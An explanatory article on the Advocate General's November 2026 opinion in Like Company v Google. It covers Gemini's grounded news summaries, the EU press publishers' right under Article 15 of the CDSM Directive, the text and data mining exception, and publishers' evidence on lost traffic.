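# The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google: Gemini's news answers and press publishers' rights in the EU

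## The lawsuit, the technology and the law behind it

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25), a dispute between a Hungarian news publisher and Google, is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, advised the judges that a chatbot which retrieves a news article and reuses it in an answer can infringe the publisher's rights in two situations. The first is when the chatbot got round a technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article. The second is when the answer reuses the article's form of expression (how it tells the story, as distinct from the facts it reports) so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He also thinks EU law generally allows developers to train models on protected works. His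 advice does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

Szpunar (2026) observes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that internet users now routinely ask chatbots about the news. Press publishers object that chatbot companies take articles from the publishers' websites without authorisation or payment. They also object that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, which costs the publishers revenue and could eventually threaten their survival. Szpunar cautions that the consequences of AI are so wide that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of them.

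### The publisher's claim

Like Company Kft. is a Hungarian company that operates several web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers Lake Balaton. Its articles are free to read, and the company earns its money from the advertisements beside them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), this revenue rises and falls with the number of people who visit each site. The company therefore earns nothing from a reader who gets the story from a chatbot and never opens the page.

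The defendant, Google Ireland Limited, belongs to the Alphabet group. It provides Google's Gemini chatbot, originally called Bard, to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék (translated in the opinion as the Budapest Regional Court). It alleges that from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024 Google continuously reproduced its articles and made them available to the public without consent, first through Bard and then through Gemini. It also alleges that Google used the articles to train the language models behind the chatbot, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion. The Court's earlier summary of the Hungarian request ends the period on 7 February 2024, but the press release and the opinion both give 31 May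 2024. Google asked the Hungarian court to dismiss the claim.

### The dolphin article

Only one example of the alleged copying has become widely known. On 21 July 2023, balatonkornyeke.hu published an article about Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer who said he had dreamed for more than 20 years of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The article was 579 words long, according to *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama.

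At some later date, an unidentified user asked Gemini for "a summary in Hungarian of the online press publication" on balatonkornyeke.hu about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. The prompt named both the website and the subject, so there was little doubt about which article the user meant.

Gemini's summary described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also described some critics' fears that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. None of this was in the article, according to Rijo's report on the opinion. The measurements are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold up to 1,875 cubic metres. Google told the Hungarian court that the answer repeated only some facts from the article, and that all the added information,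 which made up most of the answer, was "hallucination", the usual term for plausible statements that a language model generates without any basis.

The example is awkward for the publisher because a largely invented answer takes less from the article, and Szpunar doubted that this one infringes. At the hearing in Luxembourg, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, played down the dolphin answer as only one illustration of a broader problem, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. The company alleges continuous use of its publications over the whole period of the claim. Because the claim covers many articles, the period has no reason to start with the dolphin article. It starts more than five weeks before that article appeared, which led at least one commentator to suspect a mistake.

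The TechnoLlama post describes a later test of the same prompt on several chatbots. Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek gave no summary. ChatGPT wrote a 215-word summary and Gemini a 235-word one, and the post reports no direct copying in either. These were new answers from later versions of the software, so they are not evidence of what Gemini wrote for the original user, but they show how much the result of a single prompt depends on the product and the day.

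### How Gemini answers a question about the news

Gemini runs on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large volumes of text to process and generate language. Such a network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer's software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each next token. The software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The trained numbers capture a great deal about which words tend to follow which, and through that about grammar, style and the world.

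To write an answer, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Google's lawyer Zoltán Szür gave the judges a similar description, saying that the model learns linguistic patterns and can then "construct new text by predicting the next word".

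A model that works like this does not store a library of articles to retrieve, but it can occasionally reproduce a passage from its training text. Another of Google's lawyers, Albrecht Conrad, accepted at the hearing that nobody can statistically rule out an output that matches existing text. A more basic limitation for news is that the training text includes nothing published after the developer stopped gathering it, so the model's answers about later events can only be guesses.

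Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, is the remedy. It lets Gemini's models gather information from the web in real time and so makes the answers more accurate and reliable, in the description of the Court's press release. In outline, systems of this kind work as follows:

1. The user types a question, and the software assesses whether material from the web would improve the answer.
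2. If it would, the software turns the question into search terms and runs them against a search index. Gemini uses that of Google Search.
3. The software fetches text from the pages that match best.
4. It adds this text to the prompt, next to the user's question and usually out of the user's sight.
5. The model generates the answer token by token, as it always does, except that the probabilities now depend on the fetched text as well.

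Because of the last step, a grounded answer can closely resemble an article but can also depart from it. Once a report about dolphins is in the prompt, its names, figures and phrases become much more likely to appear in the answer. However, the model is not limited to the report's contents and can fill gaps with plausible text. According to the Court's summary of the request, when Gemini quotes a longer passage directly from a web page, it also highlights the page so that the user can open it with one click.

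Copying can occur at several stages, and the difference matters legally. A developer may copy articles while it gathers and processes training text. The software may copy an article when it fetches the page to ground an answer. The answer may itself be a copy if it reproduces enough of the article. Szpunar analyses each stage separately and reaches different conclusions.

The dolphin answer almost certainly came from grounding. Keller (2025), in *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, drew this conclusion from the Hungarian court's account of the facts more than a year before the opinion. The user had pointed the chatbot to a particular website and given it enough context to find a particular article. The article came out during the period of the alleged infringement, but training a large model takes months and relies on text from well before the model's release. Google had also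 told the Hungarian court that the chatbot collects data through the Google Search database. Keller, of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, compared the process to Google Translate, which also takes the live content of a web page, runs it through an AI model and gives the user a transformed version.

Keller's argument rests on dates and on the wording of the prompt, and the date of Gemini's answer is unknown. But Szpunar came to the same view. He wrote that Gemini has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer users' questions, while "nothing supports the assumption" that Google used them for training. Keller did not discuss the pool that Gemini invented. A model can add false detail to a short story even with the full article in its prompt, but so much invention might also mean that the search had passed on only a headline and a line or two. In that case, the software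 would have copied little of the article.

### The press publishers' right

Like Company relies on Article 15(1) of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive), which the EU adopted in 2019. Article 15(1) gives publishers their own right over the online use of their press publications. This right is separate from copyright, and Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in its articles.

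The reasons are in the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019), news aggregators and media monitoring services had come to depend on reusing press content, while publishers struggled to license that use and recoup their investment. Without legal recognition of publishers as rightholders, licensing and enforcement were often complex and inefficient. The lawmakers therefore set out to reward publishers' organisational and financial contribution. Recital 54 names the aggregators and monitoring services, but chatbots like Gemini arrived only after the directive had entered into force. The Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg partly because it was unsure whether legislation that predates these chatbots covers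 them.

The right belongs to publishers established in an EU member state. It protects "press publications". A press publication, such as a newspaper, magazine or news website, is a collection of mainly journalistic writing that appears under a single title and for which a publisher has editorial responsibility. The definition excludes scientific journals, as well as blogs run without the editorial control of a service provider such as a news publisher.

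Article 15(1) contains two rights, both taken from an older law, Directive 2001/29/EC (the InfoSoc Directive). The reproduction right is the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying, in whole or in part, by any means and in any form. It covers temporary copies as well as permanent ones, so the brief copy a computer makes when it fetches a web page can matter legally. The making-available right is the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit giving the public access at a place and time that each person chooses, typically by putting an article on a website.

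Publishers can assert these rights only against "information society service providers", broadly speaking businesses that offer services online at the user's request. The text of the provision, in IPPT's *Article 15*, leaves several things free:

- private or non-commercial use of press publications by individual users;
- hyperlinks;
- individual words or "very short extracts".

The directive does not define a very short extract by a number of words or characters. Recital 58 gives only the general guidance that courts should not read the exclusion for such extracts so broadly that the right loses its effect. Much of this case depends on another limit, which appears in recital 57 and not in Article 15 itself. Under that recital, the publisher's rights do not extend to "mere facts reported in press publications". A chatbot may therefore tell its users that a singer wants dolphins in Lake Balaton,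 whoever reported it first. The exceptions in the InfoSoc Directive also apply, including the one for quotation in criticism or review.

Protection under Article 15 lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication, and publications that first appeared before 6 June 2019 never had it. Article 15 therefore does not cover old news archives. By that count, the right in the dolphin article expired at the end of 2025, before the Court heard the case. The lawsuit can still proceed because it concerns uses in 2023 and 2024, when the right was in force.

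Unlike this right, copyright belongs first to the author, arises from original creative work, lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and can be asserted against private persons as well as online services. Both rights can cover the same article. Article 15 leaves the author's copyright intact, bars publishers from using their own right against the author, and entitles authors to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online services for the use of their publications. No journalist is a party to the case. According to *First AI case on copyright* (2026), the English version of an article from the Hungarian news site portfolio.hu, the European Commission regretted at the hearing that only the publisher had sued.

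A judgment on Article 15 will still matter to authors. Under recital 57, the publisher's two rights have the same scope as the rights of reproduction and making available in the InfoSoc Directive, which also gives authors their reproduction right. If the Court decides what counts as reproduction by a chatbot, lawyers in ordinary copyright cases will cite the decision, even though Article 15 protects a publisher's investment rather than a text's originality.

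The case also involves Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, the exception for text and data mining (TDM), which is the automated analysis of text and data for patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for TDM unless the rightholder has reserved that use.

### The four questions

Like Company asked the Hungarian court to consult the Court of Justice, on the ground that both sides needed to know how EU law applies to so new a technology before they could argue the rest of the case. The Hungarian court had never faced the issue and agreed. In plain words, its four questions are these:

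1. A chatbot's answer displays text that is partly identical to a press publisher's web page, and the text is long enough for Article 15 to protect it. Is that a communication to the public? If so, does it make any difference that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns?
2. Does training an LLM-based chatbot amount to reproducing the texts on which it trains?
3. If it does, does the TDM exception cover that copying?
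4. A user gives the chatbot an instruction that matches or refers to the text of an article, and the answer displays some or all of the article. Has the provider of the chatbot reproduced it?

In these questions, the referring court describes a machine that has learned patterns and predicts words. It does not mention retrieval from the web, although its own account of the facts records that Gemini gathers data through Google Search. Half of the questions concern training, and the dolphin example provides no evidence of that. The Commission argued at the hearing that the Court of Justice should accept only a small part of the questions, because some were hypothetical and unrelated to the facts. Szpunar also regards the training questions as hypothetical, and his main answer is about grounding.

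### From Budapest to Luxembourg

The case is a reference for a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, a national court with doubts about the meaning of EU law suspends its own case and puts questions to the Court of Justice. It then decides the dispute in line with the Court's answers, which also bind other national courts that face the same problem. The national court is still responsible for establishing the facts, so the Hungarian judges must determine whether Gemini gave its users answers between June 2023 and May 2024 of a kind that the Court says would infringe the press publishers' right.

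The Hungarian court decided to refer its questions on 10 March 2025, and the Court of Justice received them on 3 April. The hearing took place on 10 March 2026 before the Grand Chamber, a formation of 15 judges that the Court uses for its more important cases. Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, presided, and Octavia Spineanu-Matei was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the draft judgment. The two parties, the Commission and several member states presented arguments, according to Hengeler Mueller (2026), the law firm that represents Google. *First AI case on copyright* reports that Hungary and five other states took part, most of them on the publisher's side.

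The publisher's submissions seem to have covered more than the chatbot. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, lists Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode alongside Gemini among the services over which Like Company alleged unlawful use. AI Overviews and AI Mode put AI-generated answers into Google's search engine, where far more people see them than would ask a chatbot about a local singer. The questions before the Court, however, concern only chatbots.

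Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, two months later than scheduled. It has 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, and he concedes that it "significantly exceeds the customary length". The judges have begun to deliberate. The press release gives no date for the judgment, but at the time of the hearing Courthouse News expected it several months after the opinion.

An Advocate General is a full member of the Court but does not sit as a judge in the case. He or she studies the file, hears the parties and then publicly and independently proposes a legal solution. The role has no close counterpart in British or American courts. The Advocate General represents neither side and takes no part in the judges' deliberations. Because those deliberations are secret and end in a single judgment without dissents, the opinion often discusses the competing arguments more fully than the judgment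 does.

In most cases the judges reach the result that the Advocate General proposed. Estimates of how often vary, partly because a judgment can adopt the result without the reasoning. *First AI case on copyright* predicted, before Szpunar published his opinion, that the Court might not follow him fully. That was a guess based on the mood of the hearing, but the opinion does leave the judges room to depart from it. On the hypothetical matters, which include all of the training questions, Szpunar warns that he sometimes gives only a provisional view and reserves the right to refine it in future cases.

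## What the Advocate General advised the Court to rule

Szpunar's advice depends on the distinction between training a model on a news article and having a chatbot fetch the article to answer a user's question. In the opinion's headings, he calls training "the hypothetical part" of the case and Gemini's answers "the relevant part". He advises the judges to reject the two questions about training and to answer the two about Gemini's answers.

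The Advocate General seems to have distinguished training from answers less clearly at the March hearing than in his opinion. According to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he used the terms training, grounding and RAG interchangeably at the hearing. The same commentary argued that the law should analyse training and answers separately, as the opinion does, because a grounded answer may summarise the live web and have no connection with what the model learned.

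### Which questions the Court should answer

Before the Court of Justice answers a national court's questions, it checks that they are admissible. It presumes that a question about EU law is relevant to the national case. It normally refuses to answer only if the question clearly has no connection with the facts, the problem is hypothetical, or the national court has provided too little information for a useful answer.

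Szpunar considers two possible obstacles to the reference as a whole. One is that Like Company may not qualify for protection under Article 15, which covers only press publications. These require editorial control, and a company can operate web portals without exercising any. If Like Company exercised none, it would have no Article 15 right for Google to infringe, and its whole claim would fail because the claim does not rely on copyright.

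The other obstacle is that the request is vague. The Hungarian court gave only one example, a chatbot answer about dolphins, for a claim that covers almost a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the dispute as being about chatbot text "partially identical" to a publisher's website, but much of the dolphin answer has no counterpart in the article. The Hungarian court's questions also describe a machine that predicts words, although the answer probably came from a web search.

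Szpunar nevertheless considers the reference "admissible overall". The presumption of relevance supports this conclusion, and the Hungarian judges can still establish who controls the content of Like Company's portals. But admissibility was uncertain enough that the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, made its suggestions to the Court conditional on it.

He takes a stricter view of the training questions, for two reasons. The first is that nothing shows Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. According to ChatGPT-6's analysis of this part of the opinion, published in *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Like Company treated the dolphin answer as evidence that Google had taken in its journalism, but Szpunar found it more plausible that Gemini had retrieved the article than recalled it from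 training (points 47 to 50).

A summary is weak evidence of training because a model can summarise a page it has just fetched, whether or not it trained on that page. The details Gemini invented are also inconclusive, since a model might fill gaps with invented details when it has retained its training text only partly. Szpunar concludes which explanation is likelier, and Google has the records that could show which is correct.

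His second reason is that Article 15 covers only "online uses" of press publications, and training is not one. Even conclusive proof that Google had trained Gemini on the dolphin article would therefore not help Like Company. This reason has much wider consequences than the lack of evidence, because another publisher might find better evidence, but no publisher can rely on Article 15 against training if training is not an online use.

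The text of the directive gives publishers an argument against this reading. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 lists Article 15(1) among the rights it limits, and lawmakers would have no reason to exempt mining from a right it could never infringe. A possible reply is that some mining does form part of an online service. For example, a media monitoring company may analyse articles automatically to send its customers extracts. The reference to Article 15(1) would then have a purpose even if training language models falls outside Article 15.

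Unlike press publishers' right, authors' reproduction right is not limited to online uses, so whether developers may train models on protected works remains an important question for authors. Szpunar discusses it at length, though he considers it hypothetical in this case. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will not rule on his view that the TDM exception generally permits training.

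### Why grounding comes under Article 15

Szpunar applies similar tests to the questions about Gemini's answers and finds that the questions meet them. He accepts that Gemini has presumably used Like Company's articles to answer users, so the problem is not hypothetical. He then considers three legal reasons why Article 15 might still be irrelevant to the case.

#### Online use

The directive does not define "online use". The European Copyright Society had urged the Court to interpret the term correctly, because it determines the scope of the publishers' right. It had also pointed out that the data a chatbot retrieves are generally not used to train the model.

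Szpunar concludes that grounding is an online use, and the facts support him. The chatbot fetches an article from the publisher's website in real time, builds an answer from it and sends that answer to a user over the internet. Training mostly takes place inside the developer's own systems, before any user has asked a question, although developers also collect much of their training text from websites. A grounded answer is made from a particular article when the user asks, so grounding is much closer than training to what news aggregators were doing when the EU created the press publishers' right.

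If grounding is an online use, the directive's publishers' right covers Gemini and other chatbots that arrived after the directive, and the EU does not need a new law to include them. However, KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an analysis on a German website for IT professionals, stresses that an online use is not in itself an infringement. The right applies, but a court must still examine what the chatbot copied.

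#### Territoriality

Copyright and related rights are territorial, meaning a country's law governs only uses within its territory. This is hard to apply online, where the publisher, the server and the user may be in three different countries, so a court must decide where a use takes place.

One possible test is targeting, under which EU law applies if the service directs its activity at people in the EU. According to *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, recent EU legislation, including Article 15, appears to use this test. Szpunar had suggested a broader test in *Grand Production* (C-423/21), an earlier case about the online retransmission of television programmes. He thought EU copyright law could apply if people in the EU could access the protected content, even if the original broadcast was meant for a country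 outside the EU. The Court never ruled on the point because the national court withdrew its questions.

Gemini appears to satisfy both tests. Google Ireland provides the chatbot to users in the European Economic Area, and the disputed answer was a Hungarian summary of an article on a Hungarian website. Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) "may legitimately regulate the matter" under the principle of territoriality.

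The location of the answer is easier to establish than the location of the copy the software makes when it fetches the page, because that copy could be on a server outside the EU. The problem is greater with training, since a developer can do all the copying abroad before offering the model to anyone in Europe. Szpunar deals with training outside the EU in the hypothetical part of the opinion.

#### Uses that Article 15 leaves free

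None of the uses that Article 15 exempts plainly covers what Gemini does, so the last possible reason to reject the questions fails. Google is a provider, not an individual user. A summary gives the user more than a hyperlink does, and whether an answer contains only a "very short extract" depends on its length and wording.

Szpunar therefore finds that the use is "not manifestly free". The word "manifestly" limits this finding. At this stage he needs only to show that the questions deserve an answer, and his later reasoning leaves chatbots free to produce many answers based on news articles.

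### The proposed ruling

Szpunar takes questions 1 and 4 together. The European Copyright Society had suggested this because both concern the text that the chatbot displays. He first examines the copies that the software may make during retrieval, then the answer, and then whether the public gains access to the article and who is responsible. The table gives his advice on all four questions, as summarised in the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

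| Issue | Szpunar's advice |
|---|---|
| Training (questions 2 and 3) | Both questions are inadmissible. His additional view is that the TDM exception generally permits training. |
| Reproduction (question 4) | The publisher's right can cover the use if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures. It can also do so if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. |
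| Making available (question 1) | As a rule, there is an infringement if the article's form of expression is recognisable to that extent *systematically* in answers to users' queries about it. |
| Responsibility | The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. |

The press release says that reproduction "depends" on two factors, which could suggest that a publisher must prove both. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) reads them as alternatives, as do KIberblick and Rijo. On that reading, a chatbot that bypasses a paywall can infringe even if its answer contains only facts, and one that lawfully reads an open web page can infringe if its answer stays too close to the article's wording.

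Under Szpunar's proposal, a chatbot does not infringe the publisher's right if it reads a freely accessible article, meets no technical barrier and reports the facts in its own words. This may be the most common case. The provider needs no permission and owes the publisher nothing, because the use falls outside the publisher's exclusive right. This reasoning does not assume that the publisher has agreed, and Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse any article they leave open.

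The condition for making available is harder to meet than the one for reproduction. A single answer that closely follows an article may be a reproduction, but the word "systematically" requires a pattern across the answers users receive. A publisher would therefore need evidence of many answers, but Like Company has publicised only one.

Responsibility is a separate issue because a user's prompt starts the process, so Google could argue that any copying is the user's act. Under Szpunar's condition, a court can attribute the use to the provider without making it responsible for every answer a user manages to extract.

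The Advocate General ends his analysis with brief guidance to the Hungarian court on the dispute itself. He doubts that the dolphin answer infringes and, according to Schrepel, thinks that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place (point 238). Even if the Court accepts that chatbots can infringe the press publishers' right, Like Company could therefore still lose its case in Hungary.

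### The argument for a fair balance

EU judges often have to strike what they call a "fair balance" between intellectual property and other fundamental rights, such as freedom of information and the freedom to conduct a business. Szpunar argues that his interpretation achieves this balance.

The Advocate General starts from the purpose of the right. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he says it protects the investment in producing a press publication and does not give publishers a monopoly over the news itself. The distinction between facts and their form of expression follows from this purpose. If the first newspaper to report an event owned the facts, other newspapers and providers of online services would need its permission to cover or discuss the event.

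At point 233, as Schrepel summarises it, he argues that chatbots' answers may complement the press rather than replace it. A user might learn of a story from Gemini and then open the article to read more. At point 234, he turns to chatbots that circumvent access restrictions, and he thinks these threaten publishers and add little value. His proposed rules accordingly leave chatbots free to report facts from open pages, but let publishers act against those that break through barriers or provide a substitute for the article's text. He adds that this leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, which Schrepel disputes.

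The evidence for this account of the market is thin. Schrepel, who studies competition law, found 34 points in the opinion where Szpunar makes a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. In only one does Szpunar cite a figure, a "zero-click" statistic (how often people search without going on to visit a website) taken from a marketing site, and he notes that Google disputes it. He cites no other measurement of traffic, prices or substitution in any of the 34. Schrepel accepts that a claim can be right without a source and that several of these claims are standard. But researchers can measure whether chatbot answers send readers to newspapers or keep them away, and at point 233 Szpunar claims only that synergy is possible.

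Better data would also not solve the problem that an answer can replace an article without copying any of its wording. Someone who only wants to know whether a singer still hopes to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton has no reason to visit the website once Gemini has told them. The press publishers' right is meant to protect investment in journalism, but newsrooms spend much of their money finding out what happened, and the right does not cover the facts they discover. It protects that spending only indirectly, through the text of the article.

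According to Schrepel, Szpunar observes in point 130 of the opinion that copyright does not protect against competition as such. A publisher's loss of readers is therefore not enough to prove infringement. Recital 57 supports him because it excludes mere facts from the publishers' right. Judges who found the economic result unfair to publishers would still struggle to read a right over facts into a law whose drafters rejected one.

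Szpunar opens the opinion by comparing generative AI with the printing press, the cassette recorder and the internet, all of which disrupted how people create and consume art and information. He acknowledges that generative AI raises fundamental questions about the future of people who make their living from content it can imitate, but says intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. He notes that lawyers are considering various other ways to regulate AI.

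In an earlier case about the same right, *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23), the Advocate General accepted one way of strengthening publishers' position. The case concerned an Italian system in which a public authority determines fair compensation if a publisher and an online service cannot agree. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), he advised that member states may adopt support measures to make the right effective, provided that they do not undermine freedom of contract. The Grand Chamber later largely endorsed his opinion. But a system like Italy's sets a price for uses of protected material, so it would not obviously help a publisher whose readers get only the facts from a chatbot.

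## The publishers' case against AI news answers

Like Company argues that Google systematically reproduced its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and that the chatbot's answers went beyond the "very short extracts" that anyone may use. It also argues that the answers effectively replace visits to its websites and so undermine its advertising income, according to *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright in Landmark Case*, an account of the dispute by the Irish law firm William Fry.

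Like Company's articles are free to read, so Szpunar's proposed rule against chatbots that get round paywalls would help it little unless it had put up some other technical barrier. It needs his other rule, which covers answers that recognisably reuse an article's form of expression.

Preiss (2026), in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*, reported that Like Company was still accusing Google at the March 2026 hearing of unlawfully using press content to train Gemini. Google's lawyers replied that the chatbot does not store or reproduce protected articles. Like Company had also argued that the TDM exception does not cover such training, because it causes economic harm and Google did not do it for legitimate scientific research. The research argument is weak because Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, which contains the TDM exception, does not require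 a research purpose. The directive has a separate exception for scientific research. Szpunar found nothing to suggest that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, so the publisher's best remaining argument is about Gemini's answers.

The invented details in the dolphin answer weaken the claim of copying more than the claim about lost visits, because a wrong answer can keep a user from visiting the publisher's site as easily as a right one. A user who reads that the pool will hold 1,000 cubic metres of water would have to open the article to learn that Gemini made this up, and may see no reason to do so.

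### Why publishers say news answers should be licensed

News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026) is the most detailed recent statement of the wider argument. The association, which represents more than 2,700 news brands through national associations in thirteen countries, sent it to the European Commission in June, before Szpunar published his opinion.

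The argument starts from the cost of reporting. Publishers pay for journalists, editing and fact-checking, and they bear the risk that a story earns nothing. Online platforms have built profitable businesses on finding, ranking and reusing that reporting, and have attracted much of the advertising that used to pay for journalism. Publishers could tolerate this while search engines sent them readers. They let Google copy their pages for its index, and Google listed the pages in its search results. As Schrepel notes, Szpunar also describes the web as having rested on exchanging crawling for traffic (point 159).

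AI answers upset this bargain because Google still reads the pages but the user has less reason to visit them. News Media Europe says search engines and browsers are turning into "closed answer environments", in which companies can summarise journalism, or offer a substitute for it, without sending back traffic or money. It calls the threat to the news industry existential. It also points out that news content is valuable to large language models and argues that AI development will be sustainable only if it is based on licences.

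Newspapers have always rewritten each other's stories without paying, and the press has survived, but this is only limited evidence that rewriting by chatbots is harmless. A rival newspaper needs staff to rewrite a story, and it still has to win readers for its own version. A chatbot can produce a new version in seconds for anyone who asks, just when that person might otherwise have looked for the original.

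Publishers also distinguish between letting a search engine index an article and authorising it to answer questions from the article. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group for large media companies, did so in its response to the opinion (Kitson, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). An index entry helps readers find the article, while an AI answer may substitute for it. The council's executive director, Angela Mills Wade, said, "Publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights." She added that Google should not be able to use its control over access to audiences as leverage to obtain content for its AI services.

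Google uses the same crawler (the program that fetches web pages) for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocks it to keep its pages out of AI Overviews also risks its place in the search results. The European Publishers Council has called such blocking "self-defeating". In February 2026 the Council filed a complaint with the European Commission, alleging that Google is abusing its dominance in search through AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission had opened its own investigation two months earlier.

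Szpunar further supported the argument about indexing on 19 November 2026, in an opinion on a Belgian law about payments to publishers and artists. He advised that the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers put their own articles on an online service. But when a service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, he considers this a separate act covered by the publisher's exclusive right, according to the Court of Justice's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He added that publishers must still be able to refuse such use or allow it for free.

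This helps publishers only if the chatbot "reuses" the article in the legal sense. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot that reports only the facts from an open page does not reuse it, so publishers would still earn nothing from such answers.

Long before chatbots became a concern, many publishers hoped Article 15 would bring them significant income. News Media Europe calls the right largely a commercial failure. It cites an estimate from the Press Database and Licensing Network that in a country of five million people, a united press organisation that had agreements with both Microsoft and Google might receive about €1.25 million a year. If that were divided among a thousand titles, each could get as little as €1,000 after costs.

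News Media Europe blames the platforms, accusing them of delaying negotiations, withholding data and mixing payments for the right with other commercial deals. It notes that the French competition authority fined Google up to €500 million in 2021 over such practices. The low prices might also mean that headlines and short extracts were worth little to the platforms. If so, licences for full AI answers could be worth much more, which is one reason publishers care about how the Court defines the right.

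Publishers want control over the use of their articles as well as payment. News Media Europe opposes any scheme that would force publishers to license their articles. It wants voluntary licences, individual or collective, with arbitration available when a publisher asks for it. Some publishers may prefer to keep their journalism out of chatbots altogether, which they could not do under a compulsory licence, even a paid one.

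### The evidence on lost traffic

Reuters reports in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) that traffic to websites such as Like Company's has dwindled as AI summaries increasingly take the place of search results with links. It gives no figures. News Media Europe cites data from Spain and Denmark that make the claim plausible but do not show how much of the loss is due to AI.

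The Spanish data come from the market research company GfK, which presented them to a European Parliament committee. News Media Europe does not say who paid for the research. By December 2025, 52% of people in Spain had used an AI tool such as a chatbot in the previous month, not counting AI within search engines. About 1 in 434 AI sessions led to a visit to a publisher's site.

That ratio appears to count AI sessions of every kind, including those in which people wanted help with an email or code. If one session in twenty was about the news, and these sessions produced all the visits to publishers, the rate for news sessions would be about 1 in 22, which is still low but much less extreme. News Media Europe also infers that roughly 99.7% of sessions stay within the AI platforms. This does not follow, because a user who does not visit a publisher may still visit a shop or an encyclopedia.

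GfK's figures on search are more informative. The share of searches that led to no external site rose from about 62% in January 2024 to about 72% in October 2025. The share that led to a site therefore fell by about a quarter, from about 38% to 28%. People would have had to search about 36% more often for websites to receive as many visits as before.

News Media Europe links this increase to AI Overviews, which Google introduced in Spain in May 2025, and to AI Mode, which followed later that year. The timing fits, but the first measurement predates the Spanish launch of AI Overviews by 16 months, so part of the increase may have happened earlier and for other reasons. Most searches already ended without a visit before that launch. A better test would compare similar news searches with and without an AI summary.

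The Danish analysis is larger and more directly about the press, but it comes from two organisations with an interest in the result. Danske Medier is a trade association for Danish media companies, and DPCMO negotiates licences on behalf of publishers. They analysed almost 1.8 billion internet sessions between January 2024 and January 2026, with these results:

- Google's AI Mode sent 0% of its users on to media websites.
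- Google as a whole supplied about 13% of the traffic to Danish media, and up to 24% for several local and regional outlets.
- Time spent on AI services rose by more than 600%.
- Time spent on Google searches that ended without a click more than doubled after the launch of AI Mode.

The 600% increase is hard to interpret without the starting level, because AI services were new and many people had barely used them in January 2024. The AI Mode finding is more striking, but it does not measure how many of those users would otherwise have opened a news article.

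The Danish and Spanish figures together give a rough estimate of the damage. If visits from Google to Danish media fell by a quarter, as the share of Spanish searches leading to a website did, an average Danish outlet would lose about 3% of its total traffic. A local outlet that gets 24% of its traffic from Google would lose about 6%. If all of Google's users switched to AI Mode and it still sent nobody to other sites, the losses would be 13% and 24%. This estimate assumes that news searches behave like other searches, and it leaves out people who used to go directly to a news site and now ask a chatbot. It still suggests that the danger to publishers comes mainly from a further shift to AI search, and that local publishers are the most exposed.

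Like Company is a local publisher of this kind, but these figures are weak evidence of its own losses. Its claim covers a period ending on 31 May 2024, almost a year before AI Overviews arrived in Spain, and the Court's questions concern the chatbot, which far fewer people used then. To show that Gemini reduced its visits in that period, Like Company would need its own visitor numbers and some evidence of how many people had asked Gemini about its stories.

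Szpunar relied on even less evidence about traffic. Schrepel found only one zero-click statistic in the opinion, and Google disputes it. Google's public reply to the opinion did not address lost traffic. According to Kitson, a spokesperson said that Gemini learns linguistic patterns "to create original outputs rather than replicating content", and that publishers have extensive controls and can opt out.

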